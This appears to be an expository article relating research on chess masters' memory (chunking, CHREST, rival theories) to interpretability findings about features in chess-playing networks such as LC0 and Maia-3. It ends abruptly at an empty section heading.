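# What Research on Human Expertise Predicts About Features in Trained Neural Networks

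## Background: expert memory experiments and features in networks

Research on human expertise bears on the open question of whether we should expect a highly trained neural network to store its skill as a short list of variables that a person could name, if human experts do not. Psychologists have studied expertise for more than a century, most closely in chess, where Elo ratings measure skill and archives of real games supply test material. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside trained networks to work out what those numbers represent, and many hope to find quantities that a person can name. Chess is a good place to compare people and networks because both play the same game from the same positions, and researchers have looked at how both store their knowledge of it.

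### De Groot's recall task

In the recall task, a player looks for a few seconds at an unfamiliar position from a real game and then rebuilds it from memory. Researchers later developed theories of chess memory to explain the version that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot described in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), first published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot wanted to know what separates a master from a good player. An earlier Russian team had compared masters with people who did not play chess, so the masters' large lead in that study might have come from mere familiarity with the board.

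De Groot tested four people: the grandmaster Max Euwe, himself as a weak representative of the masters, the 1942 champion of Utrecht, and a weaker player. The positions came from obscure master games. The players saw each position for 2 to 15 seconds, and the two weaker players got slightly longer on the shortest exposures. They then took about half a minute to organize what they remembered. Euwe and de Groot dictated the position from memory. The other two found that too difficult, so they set up the pieces on a board while they talked.

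De Groot gave a point for each correctly placed piece and took points off for misplaced, missing or added pieces. He also gave small bonuses for correctly remembering a relation between pieces and for correctly reporting who had more material. Fourteen positions counted towards the result.

| Player | Points (of 234) | Share | Perfect positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (Euwe) | 217 | 93% | 5 |
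| Master (de Groot) | 217 | 93% | 4 |
| Expert (Utrecht champion) | 158 | 68% | 0 |
| Weakest player | 119 | 51% | 0 |

*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), which compares four theories of chess memory, reports that the grandmaster recalled 93% of the pieces and the weakest subject barely 50%. Gobet places the weakest subject at about class A, a competent club level. These percentages are strictly shares of points, including bonuses, rather than of pieces. There were also only four players, one per class, and one of them was the experimenter. But the basic finding has held up well, and Gobet lists replications of the experts' advantage in Go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball.

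De Groot explained masters' better recall of chess positions by proposing that they take in a position as a few "large complexes", such as a castled king or a pawn structure, which they know from experience. Later theorists developed these into chunks, familiar patterns that a player recognises as one unit. The masters' lead in recall shrinks sharply when the pieces are placed at random.

One position shows that this kind of memory can be only loosely tied to a variable we can name, such as the material balance. The position had 22 pieces, with Black two minor pieces (bishops or knights) ahead, and the players saw it for about five seconds. Euwe reproduced it perfectly. De Groot made one small error, but he was still counting the material when the time ran out and worked out the balance properly only afterwards. The Utrecht champion placed 17 pieces correctly but thought the material was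 equal. The weakest player could place very few pieces but had the material roughly right, and so judged it better than the much stronger champion. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single position and the reports are introspective.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call each output of the weighting step a neuron and its value on a given input its activation. A layer with *d* neurons turns every input into *d* activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space.

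A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of much of the current theory, treats features as directions in activation space. If a chess network has a direction for "one of my pawns stands here", activations far along that direction strongly represent such a pawn. Treating features as directions is a working convention. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025) concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

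The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own neuron. That fails as soon as there are more features than neurons, and the alternative is superposition: the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colour. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three colours. Let red, green and blue be three arrows of equal length, spread evenly around a circle. A colour with amounts *r*, *g* and *b* then becomes the point

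*h* = *r* (1, 0) + *g* (−1/2, √3/2) + *b* (−1/2, −√3/2).

A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so no later layer could tell them apart. But if no input contains more than two of the three colours, salmon cannot occur and each point matches only one set of amounts. Superposition depends on this condition, called sparsity, which means that only a few features are active on any one input.

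Sparsity does not remove the overlap. Take a colour with one unit of red and one of green. A readout along the red arrow gives 1/2 instead of 1, because the green arrow points partly against the red one. A readout along blue, which is absent, gives −1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in their survey of theory and methods, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero removes the false blue reading but leaves the red and green readings at half their true size. According to the survey, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can use a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

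Chess looks well suited to superposition. A strong player knows a great many patterns, but any one position contains only a few of them, so a network could in principle represent far more patterns than it has dimensions. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect only in very small networks and cautioned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

### The networks

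AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers have since found human chess concepts in its activations. Leela Chess Zero (LC0) is an open re-creation of AlphaZero whose recent networks reach grandmaster level even without search, meaning they pick a move without calculating variations. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which learned from human games. It takes both players' ratings as an input and predicts the move a person would make, with 57.1% accuracy. Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned to predict the next piece of a text.

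LC0 and Maia-3 are useful to compare because Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 and a version of LC0 on the same architecture. This architecture gives each of the 64 squares its own set of activations, so a researcher can see on which square a feature is active. If the two networks stored chess differently, the first explanation to consider would be the games they learned from, although they also differ in size.

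### Three ways of finding features

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a concept applies. The researcher picks the concept in advance, for instance "the king is in check", and trains the probe on many labelled positions. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence to a full explanation of the network's computation, and they put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top need an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes a feature from the computation and measures how the network's behaviour changes.

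Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept first. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and it learns to rebuild the activations of the network being studied as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a given entry is most active and try to name that entry.

A transcoder is built in much the same way, but it imitates a layer's computation by taking the layer's input and reproducing its output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on LC0 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each input, their transcoder scores every entry in its dictionary, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and adds up the output directions of the remaining entries, weighted by their scores.

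The choice of tool biases the answer to the question about nameable variables. A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, which usually has a name already. Dictionary methods can find features that nobody has a word for, but somebody then has to interpret them.

### Feature format and legible variables

Feature format is the form in which a network holds its knowledge. It covers how specific a feature is, whether it is tied to a place, whether it takes values, and where the network computes it. A network that plays well around castled kings might have a single feature for king safety, with a value that runs from poor to good. Or it might have several hundred on-or-off features for particular arrangements of king and pawns. Both formats could lead to the same moves.

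A legible variable is a feature that a person can name and whose values a person can check against the input. Material balance is the standard chess example. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, and anyone who adds up both sides and subtracts will get the same number. Chess networks contain legible variables, at least simple ones. Lin and colleagues found an LC0 feature that, in their sample, was active on every square holding one of the player's own pawns and on no other squares.

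They also found features that matched their descriptions poorly. One came from Lorsa, a companion tool that decomposes attention, the part of the network that moves information between squares. The best description they could give was a threat of check from an enemy rook or queen. They tested this with a rule that the enemy piece must be able to reach the target within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. When the feature was active, the rule held 98.3% of the time. But the feature was active on only 39.5% of the squares where the rule held, so it also depends on something the rule does not capture.

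That makes it only a candidate for a feature that is not a legible variable. The missing condition may have a simple name that no one has tried yet. Lin and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which the dictionary breaks one broad concept into several narrower features. If so, the narrowness could come from the dictionary and not from LC0.

### From experts to networks

The reasoning that connects the psychology to the networks has two premises and a conclusion.

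1. Experts and networks both learn from very many examples in the same structured domain.
2. Similar pressures produce similar storage.
3. So findings on one inform expectations about the other.

The first premise is fairly safe for chess. De Groot concluded that experience is the foundation of the master's performance, and according to the chunking theory that Gobet reviews, expertise takes at least ten years of practice and study. LC0 and Maia-3 also gained their skill from very large numbers of games. It is harder to decide which human expert to compare language models with.

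The second premise is the doubtful one, because human players face some pressures that a network does not. In the chunking theory, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and a new chunk takes about eight seconds to learn. A chess network has all 64 squares available at once and is limited by the width and number of its layers. One can still argue that a shared pressure should lead both to favour large, specific patterns. A player who can hold only about seven chunks benefits from packing several pieces into each, and a layer in which too many active features would interfere benefits if each active feature covers a large part of the position. This argument is plausible, but training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

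Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that networks store the same patterns as people. Image models often recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide, while people go by its shape. A small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, a method that people wouldn't normally use for this task and that researchers understood only in retrospect. Equal performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that a network and a person store the same patterns. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, however, point to a resemblance between networks and brains. The human neuron known for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, much as a neuron in a network responds to several features. This resemblance concerns how patterns are distributed among neurons, and it doesn't show which patterns either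 system stores.

If a chess network turned out to store the game quite differently from a master, that would count against the second premise but not against the psychological findings. A match would be weaker evidence for the premise than it looks, because the cause could lie in chess itself. Kings castled behind a row of pawns appear in a large share of games, and almost any learner sensitive to frequency would pick them up.

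The results on human memory and on features in networks are published, but the predictions that lead from one to the other are derivations. De Groot and Gobet wrote about people and did not predict what a transcoder would find in LC0, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Monroe and colleagues designed their work to test theories of chess memory. The argument about a shared pressure towards large patterns is also a derivation. The doubts about the second premise rest on published examples, which Sharkey and colleagues use to make a different argument, that researchers have to reverse-engineer networks because they cannot assume that networks work as people do.

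## How experts store familiar patterns as chunks

De Groot did not work out how memory holds the master's "large complexes", or how a player finds the right one in a few seconds. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed a mechanism, which became chunking theory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they gave the recall task to a master, a class A player and a beginner, who had five seconds for each look at the board. On middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. The master's score was lower than Euwe's 93%, but some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not getting the sense of them. On nine calmer positions, the master reached 81%, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%.

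Two further findings suggest that the master had more patterns in memory rather than a better general memory. When the players got more five-second looks at the same position, the master gained no more pieces per look than the others. The master also recognised four of the nine calmer positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so already knowing those games explains little of the master's lead. Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master remembers 20 or more pieces but short-term memory holds only about five items, each item must contain four or five pieces.

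### From a glance to a move

CHREST, a computer model developed from chunking theory, simulates those five seconds. The simulated eye lands on a square, and the program takes in the pieces up to two squares away in every direction. It sorts them through a discrimination net, a tree of tests on the input. If the tests lead to a stored chunk, the program puts a pointer to that chunk into short-term memory, and the eye moves to another square. People make about 20 fixations in five seconds, so the program also makes 20.

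Chase and Simon thought the most reasonable assumption was that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, while the contents stay in long-term memory. A label for a five-piece chunk would take up no more room than a label for a single pawn, so players could remember many pieces despite a small short-term memory. To rebuild the position, they would follow each label to its chunk and retrieve the pieces one after another, at a few hundred milliseconds each.

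A recognised chunk also brings moves to mind. In the theory, chunks serve as the "if" half of if-then rules, and the "then" half is a move or plan to consider. For instance, a player with Black who sees a castled king without its usual knight on f3 might think at once of sacrificing a bishop on h2. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, mention an extension of CHREST that plays chess purely by recognising patterns, though it plays weakly.

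### A castled king in the discrimination net

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, give the castled king as an example of a chunk. It consists of white pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the white king on g1 and a white knight on f3. The letters a to h name the board's columns from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name its rows, starting from White's side. If the program's eye lands on g2, its field of view covers e1 to h4, which includes all five pieces.

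Every test in CHREST checks the next item in view. Suppose the net already contains this chunk and CHREST takes the pieces in the order above. The pawn on f2 determines the first branch at the top of the tree, the pawn on g2 determines the next, and the pawn on h2, the king and the knight determine the remaining three. At about 10 milliseconds each, the five tests take about 50 milliseconds, and CHREST needs roughly another 50 to store the pointer.

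A small change to a familiar pattern can remove much of the benefit of knowing it. Suppose White has pushed the last pawn to h3. The program follows the branches for f2 and g2, then finds none for a pawn on h3. According to *A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993), which describes the first version of CHREST, the program never goes back up the tree to try another route. So it retrieves a chunk of only two pawns, even though four of the five pieces stand where the larger chunk has them.

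The program learns from such failures in two ways. It can grow a new branch, in this case for the pawn on h3, which creates a new chunk and takes about 8 seconds. Or it can add pieces to the stored picture of an existing chunk, which takes about 1 second. A picture can therefore contain pieces that no test has checked. If the tests stop at the king but the picture also includes a knight on f3, the program will recognise the chunk even when the knight stands on e2, and will wrongly put the knight on f3. Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, identify this as the main reason why CHREST puts pieces on wrong squares.

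The time to learn a chunk matters most for the theory. At 8 seconds per chunk, a player cannot learn even one during a five-second look, so recall has to depend on chunks already in memory. The 8-second figure comes from EPAM, an older general model of perception and memory, and from experiments on learning verbal material. It was not chosen to fit the chess results, which makes the good fit more impressive. The later CHREST model changed other values. It takes 2 seconds instead of 1 to add to an existing chunk, and its short-term memory holds three chunks, where the original theory allowed about seven.

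### How many chunks a master has

The usual estimate of 50,000 chunks comes from MAPP, a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin published in 1973. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MAPP selected a conspicuous piece, checked whether the cluster around it was a familiar chunk, and if so stored a symbol for the chunk. It repeated this until no conspicuous pieces remained or it had stored seven chunks. It then rebuilt the position by turning the symbols back into pieces on squares.

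MAPP did better than class A players and worse than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from the number of patterns in the program to the number it would need to match the best players. Gobet gives their range as 10,000 to 100,000 chunks. Simon and Chase noted that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words. Nobody has counted the chunks in a master's memory, and Gobet, in *Chunks*, describes the 50,000 figure as a product of computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation.

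Later simulations make it clearer how such an extrapolation works and how far to trust it. Gobet and Simon let a simplified CHREST learn from several thousand positions from grandmaster games and stopped it at 14 points to test its recall, up to a net of 70,000 chunks. In these simulations, recall followed the formula

recall (%) = *a* + *b* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of chunks and *a* and *b* are constants. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation.

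Recall grows with the logarithm of *N*, so it improves by the same amount each time the number of chunks doubles. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 chunks helps as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000, which means that each chunk added in the second range contributes, on average, a twenty-fifth as much. The likely reason is that a program that learns from positions as it encounters them soon meets common patterns, such as the castled king, and most of the patterns it learns later are rare. A rare pattern seldom appears in a test position, so learning it barely changes the average score, although it may help a great deal in the few positions that contain it.

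Overlap could produce a similar curve, because a new chunk adds nothing to recall if older chunks already cover its pieces. Gobet and Simon scored recall by counting every piece that appeared in any recognised chunk, with no limit on short-term memory and no penalty for mistakes. The curve therefore measures how much of a typical position the stored chunks cover, which is more than a person could report.

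Under the same formula, a small error in measured recall produces a large error in any estimate of *N*. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in chunks adds 15 percentage points to recall. Then an error of 5 points in the master's score changes the estimated number of chunks by a factor of about 2.2. That may be one reason why Simon and Gilmartin's range was so wide.

More recent work hasn't narrowed the estimate, and the evidence allows little more precision than "tens of thousands or more". In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon simulated masters with a net of 300,000 chunks, six times the usual figure. After a five-second presentation, it still scored 8% below the human masters. They acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how large a master's net is. The critic Dennis Holding argued for about 2,500 chunks, assuming that one chunk can serve for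 the same pattern in different colours and places, but the evidence on location counts against that assumption.

The figures also show that chunks are only part of what a master learns. At 8 seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours to learn, and 300,000 would take about 667 hours. Both are far less than the ten years that chunking theory allows for becoming an expert. Part of the gap is because players don't spend every minute learning new chunks, and they have to come across the rare patterns first. Gobet adds that experts also have to learn the moves and plans that go with the chunks, and the links between them.

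### Recall of random positions

If chess masters recall positions by recognising familiar chunks, they should lose most of their advantage when the pieces are in random places. In Chase and Simon's experiment, playing strength made no difference on random positions, and all three players recalled them worse than the beginner had recalled real ones. This became a textbook result, but it came from three people and a handful of positions, far too few to detect a small advantage.

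Strong chess players generally recall even random positions slightly better than weak players do. Gobet and Simon (1996) found this in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, a review of experiments in which players saw such positions for 3 to 10 seconds. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters placed 5.5 pieces on average and the weakest players 2.6. Most of the experiments had not found a significant difference on their own, because the effect is small and they tested few people.

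Chunking theory can explain both why this lead exists and why it is small. Randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar group of two or three, and a player who knows more groups will notice more of them. In Gobet and Simon's simulations, recall of random positions rose slowly as the net grew, up to 23.4% of the pieces, or nearly six on a board of 25, which is close to the masters' 5.5. The first version of CHREST had fitted people less well, recalling 7.8 pieces from random positions, about twice as many as human players.

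Critics of the theory proposed the best test of it. Vicente and Wang argued in 1998 that experts recall more because they use the constraints of the game to narrow down what a position might contain. Ordinary random positions keep some of these constraints, since experimenters take the pieces from a real game and change only their squares. A master can still count on one king for each side and will rarely see more than two knights of one colour. So Vicente and Wang proposed choosing the pieces at random as well, and predicted that the experts' advantage would then disappear.

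Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. One of their positions had three black knights and three white bishops. Even so, stronger players recalled slightly more pieces (a correlation of 0.34 between rating and recall). The difference between an average club player and a grandmaster was about 1.25 pieces, and CHREST had predicted about 1.5. Gobet and Waters also checked whether stronger players had better visual memories, handled the computer better, tried harder or guessed more, and found that none of these explained the result.

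CHREST matched human recall less closely on positions in which a third of the pieces were random. Its largest net recalled 53% of the pieces, while the grandmasters recalled 28%. Gobet and Waters suspect that some players concentrated on one part of the board instead of trying to remember all of it. Restricting the program to two rows brought its scores closer to the human ones, but Gobet and Waters had not recorded the players' strategies.

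People sometimes place six or seven pieces from a random position in quick succession, which CHREST cannot do. Gobet and Simon found that many of these groups were not patterns that occur in real games. They suggest that players were remembering descriptions, such as three white pawns on a diagonal that starts from a1. If so, people can describe a position in words when they don't recognize its patterns, and they remember some of it as named properties.

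### Two rival accounts of what is stored

The two main rivals to chunking theory are Holding's SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge) theory and the long-term working memory theory of Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch. The theories differ considerably on storage format and also differ in what they imply about random positions.

| Theory | What memory holds | Experts' expected lead on random positions |
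|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Very many specific groups of pieces | Small |
| SEEK | General themes and typical positions, partly in words | None |
| Long-term working memory | A mental board with 64 squares to fill, plus broader patterns | Large |

According to Holding's SEEK theory, a master stores the gist of a position, either as a set of common themes or as a typical position with some deviations. Holding thought that most chess knowledge is general and that much of it is verbal. Of the three theories, SEEK fits best with the hope of finding variables that a person can name. Some evidence supports it. Players who had only counted the pieces on white and black squares later recalled a position less well than players who had looked for the best move, though the difference disappeared when the players knew in advance that they would have to rebuild the position.

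The evidence goes against Holding's emphasis on words. In one experiment, players did a second task while they looked at the position. A verbal task hardly affected their recall, while a visual and spatial task cut it by more than two thirds. SEEK also doesn't explain why masters do better on random positions, which have no gist. Gobet complains that Holding described the theory only in words and left its mechanisms too vague to program. That makes SEEK hard to test, but it could still be right about the format in which players remember positions.

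Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that a strong chess player has a ready-made mental board and can quickly store each piece in long-term memory under its square. When the psychologist Neil Charness had players do another task for 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Storage in long-term memory would explain this small drop better than chunking theory does, because if players held the position only as a few pointers in short-term memory, the other task should have displaced those pointers.

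The most direct evidence for a mental board comes from one strong player who had memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board. When the experimenters named a square, the player reported what stood on it within about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time. But the experimenters did not test the player on random positions, so the speed could have come from familiar chunks.

The idea that masters store positions on a mental board fits poorly with results from random material. Even with a full minute to study a random position, masters recalled only about 17 of 26 pieces. Positions from real games also pose a problem for the idea when few pieces remain. Chase and Simon's master placed only about 8 of the 12 to 15 pieces in endgames, although a mental board with 64 squares should have had room for all of them.

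Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who read out chess moves at a rate of one every two seconds while players followed the game in their heads. After 15 moves, masters knew almost perfectly where the pieces stood, both in real games and in games made of random legal moves. When the random moves were illegal, the masters' recall fell below 20%. Chunking theory can explain the difference, because legal moves lead away from familiar patterns only slowly, while illegal ones destroy them quickly. If masters relied on a mental board instead, they should recall all three kinds of game equally well.

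Gobet allows for a looser reading of Ericsson and Kintsch, in which players store whole patterns rather than single pieces. This version fits the data much better, but it explains them mostly through pattern recognition and makes little use of the mental board.

Gobet concludes that chunking theory does better than its reputation suggests, and that template theory, which adds large chunks with slots to fill, does best. But Gobet developed template theory with Simon, who also helped create chunking theory, and Gobet worked out the rival theories' predictions where their own authors had left gaps. Template theory also borrows from the other theories and came after many of the results it explains, so its good fit to those results is only moderate support. Vicente and Wang's test is stronger evidence because opponents proposed it and the result could have gone against the theory. The test supports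 the idea that experts store many specific patterns, but it doesn't rule out that they store general knowledge too.

### What to expect in a trained network

If a chess network stored its skill as chunking theory describes, it would contain very many detectors, most of them for particular combinations of pieces. One might respond only when all five pieces of a castled-king position are in place, and another only when the h-pawn is on h3 instead. A store of 50,000 chunks can't consist mainly of single pieces, because there are only 736 ways to put one piece of a given type and colour on one square (pawns can't stand on the first or last row).

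A feature like this would be easy to interpret, since anyone can check whether five pieces stand on five squares. But it would not be a graded variable such as king safety, and nobody could take in a list of 50,000 such features. If networks store chess as chunks, an interpretability researcher might understand each feature and still have no short description of how the network plays.

The network should also learn frequent patterns first. A small network, or one early in training, should have features for common castled-king positions and pawn structures, which make up more than half of the typical patterns Chase and Simon identified for their master. Longer training or a larger network would add features for rarer patterns, and each new feature would improve average play by less than the one before. Ablating the feature for a rare pattern should barely change average play, but should noticeably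 change play in the few positions where the pattern occurs.

Among the rival theories, SEEK would suggest fewer and more general features, closer to the themes a chess teacher would name. Ericsson and Kintsch's mental board would suggest a record of which piece stands on which square. LC0 and Maia-3 receive that record as their input, so finding it inside them would reveal little about how they store their skill.

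The prediction could easily fail because CHREST and neural networks learn so differently. CHREST adds one complete chunk at a time and never deletes it. Training a neural network changes many weights slightly after each batch of examples, and the result need not split into separate patterns. A network could respond partially to a castled king with one pawn out of place, whereas CHREST would take a different branch. The expectation that common patterns are learned first is more likely to hold, but almost any learner sensitive to frequency would meet it, however it stores patterns, so that order alone would not show that a network stores chunks. To show that, researchers would need to find features that respond to a whole combination but not when one of its pieces is missing.

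## Chunk-like pattern detectors in trained networks

One objection to looking for chunks in a chess network is that the reason people chunk doesn't seem to apply to it. People chunk because their short-term memory holds only a few items, and the network has no such store.

The human evidence for this argument is strong. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson tested four masters, four club players and four novices. In most cases, the players placed no more than three chunks when they rebuilt a position. On a computer display, some of the masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces. If three chunks cover 25 pieces, they average about eight pieces each, so the large size of a master's chunks follows almost directly from their small number.

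This arithmetic doesn't apply to LC0. BT4, the version that Lin and colleagues studied, has 15 layers and holds 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares after every layer. Each layer adds its results to the existing numbers, so the network never has to discard information about a pawn on one square to store a rook on another.

### Limits that networks do have

The best reply is that networks have other limits, some of which also favour stored patterns. These limits don't all favour the same properties of chunks.

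One such limit is the width of a layer. Superposition works only while few features are active at once, so replacing five features for the pieces of a castled king with one for the whole pattern would greatly reduce the number of active features. But the network would need a detector for every useful combination, and pieces can combine in far more ways than there are pieces. Limited width therefore favors specific detectors that are rarely active, but it wouldn't lead a network to stop at three or four of them or to discard the features for individual pieces, which later layers may still need.

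Depth is also limited. A player can keep studying a position, while LC0 without search has 15 layers in which to compute a move. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters in Othello, where a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Working out which discs flip requires knowing who owned them before the move. Othello-GPT computes ownership only in its later layers, so its early layers can't use the result when processing the next move. It therefore can't have a single reusable mechanism for computing flips that takes its own earlier results as input. A reply in the same discussion suggests that a large set of partial rules may be close to the best this architecture allows. Limited depth favours many detectors working in parallel, but it doesn't favour large ones, because a rule about three squares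 takes less computation than a rule about fifteen pieces.

Training also favors whatever reduces the average error, so common patterns in the data should appear in the network's activity. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, call this the reflection hypothesis. They trained a small network that reads one letter at a time to predict the next letter in strings where ABCD recurred, first alone and then among other letters. In both cases, a pattern of activity recurred along with ABCD. When they replaced the network's state and input with those from another point in the sequence, the prediction changed accordingly. But Wu and colleagues use "chunk" for a region of activity that a group of neurons often returns to, which is looser than a stored pattern. A network could repeatedly return to the same state without having a separate detector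 for whatever caused it.

Long training can make a network rely less on stored patterns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later shifts abruptly to a method that also works on new ones. The network's internal complexity typically falls at that point.

The objection therefore removes the reason to expect a few large units in a network, but there are still good reasons to expect many specific detectors, at least where the network can't learn a compact general method.

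### Taking LC0 apart

The fullest evidence on chunk-like detectors in chess comes from Lin and colleagues' decomposition of LC0. BT4, the LC0 network they studied, is a good subject because it plays well even without search, winning all five games against a player rated above 2100.

To build their dictionaries, Lin and colleagues ran BT4 on positions from human games on the website Lichess and recorded its activations on 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million full boards. They trained one transcoder for each layer, with 16,384 entries, of which 30 are active on any square. A transcoder covers only the part of a layer that works on one square at a time, so for attention they used Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). For a given square, a Lorsa feature scores how much every square should contribute, reads a single number from each, and writes the sum of these numbers, weighted by the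 scores, along one fixed direction. A researcher can therefore trace a feature's activity on h7 back to, for example, a bishop on d3.

With as many Lorsa features as transcoder entries, the whole decomposition has 491,520 features. Lin and colleagues chose the dictionary sizes, so it means nothing that this total is about ten times the usual estimate of a master's chunks. The dictionaries account for more than 60% of the variation in what each component computes, but they may leave much of it unexplained, especially in the middle attention layers. LC0 learned from its own games, while the dictionaries come from human games, so they might lack patterns that matter mainly in LC0's own play.

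Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored samples of features on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged how consistent each feature's active squares were and how complex the pattern seemed.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Raw neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players did not know which kind of unit they were rating, and for Lorsa features they saw only the active squares, not the squares that contributed. The gap in consistency is large enough to take seriously even with three raters. It suggests that dictionary directions separate LC0's knowledge much more cleanly than neurons do. The complexity scores are harder to interpret, since a neuron with no visible pattern may have received a low score only because there was nothing to describe. Still, if most features were elaborate arrangements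 of many pieces, their scores would probably be above the middle of the scale.

### Simple detectors and tactical ones

Ratings can't show whether a label is right, so Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for about twenty features and checked those rules against the board. Precision is how often the rule holds on squares where the feature is active. Recall is how often the feature is active on squares where the rule holds.

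| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook gives check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that forces the loss of the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
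| A pawn capture that gives check or wins the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| A square of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The knight detector is an ordinary, legible variable in the first layer that does little more than copy the input. By contrast, the rule for the skewer detector describes a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen, because the king has to step out of check and expose the piece behind it. This feature is active in only a small fraction of cases.

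Suppose the rule holds on 1,000 squares and the feature is active on 116 of them. Covering every case would take at least nine detectors of this coverage (1,000 / 116 ≈ 8.6), and more if they overlapped. The same calculation gives at least ten for the queen's mating threats and thirteen for the pawn captures. These minimums assume detectors as narrow as the measured one and are not counts of detectors in LC0. Some of the other detectors could be much broader, and LC0 may not detect some skewers.

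Low recall is consistent with an expert who knows many particular skewers but has no single concept of a skewer, though it has at least two other explanations. The dictionary may have split one feature into several entries. Or there may be absorption, in which a general entry fails to activate in certain cases because a more specific entry already includes its direction. Absorption helps a dictionary limited to 30 active entries per square, because it can use one entry where it would otherwise need two. Lin and colleagues think splitting or absorption is likely. In either case, LC0 could still represent "skewer" as a single variable, and the division into nine detectors would come from the dictionary.

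The property in the last row of the table, "a square of the same colour as the king's square", is very simple and general, and nobody would call it a chunk. Yet a feature that fits it with 100% precision has a recall of 8.6%, lower than the skewer detector's. Low recall is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents a chunk, unless someone can say what the cases it covers have in common.

There was also no skewer in 28.5% of the places where the skewer detector was active, so its rule has the wrong boundary and isn't merely too broad. Lin and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because they counted a feature as active whenever it exceeded a tenth of its maximum. They also call the precision of their features consistently high, particularly for rare tactical patterns. That seems generous, because five of their six tactical features have a precision between 64.5% and 83.5%.

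One way to tell narrow knowledge from a dictionary that splits one concept into several features is to compare the directions in which the features write. Lin and colleagues did this for three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that all carry information about a bishop's control to the squares it reaches. The cosine similarities between their directions were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 would mean identical directions and a random pair averages 0.17. The three features therefore seem to represent the same variable. Similar alignment among the various skewer detectors would suggest a single concept, while unrelated directions would greatly strengthen the case for separate stored patterns.

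### Features behind rival moves

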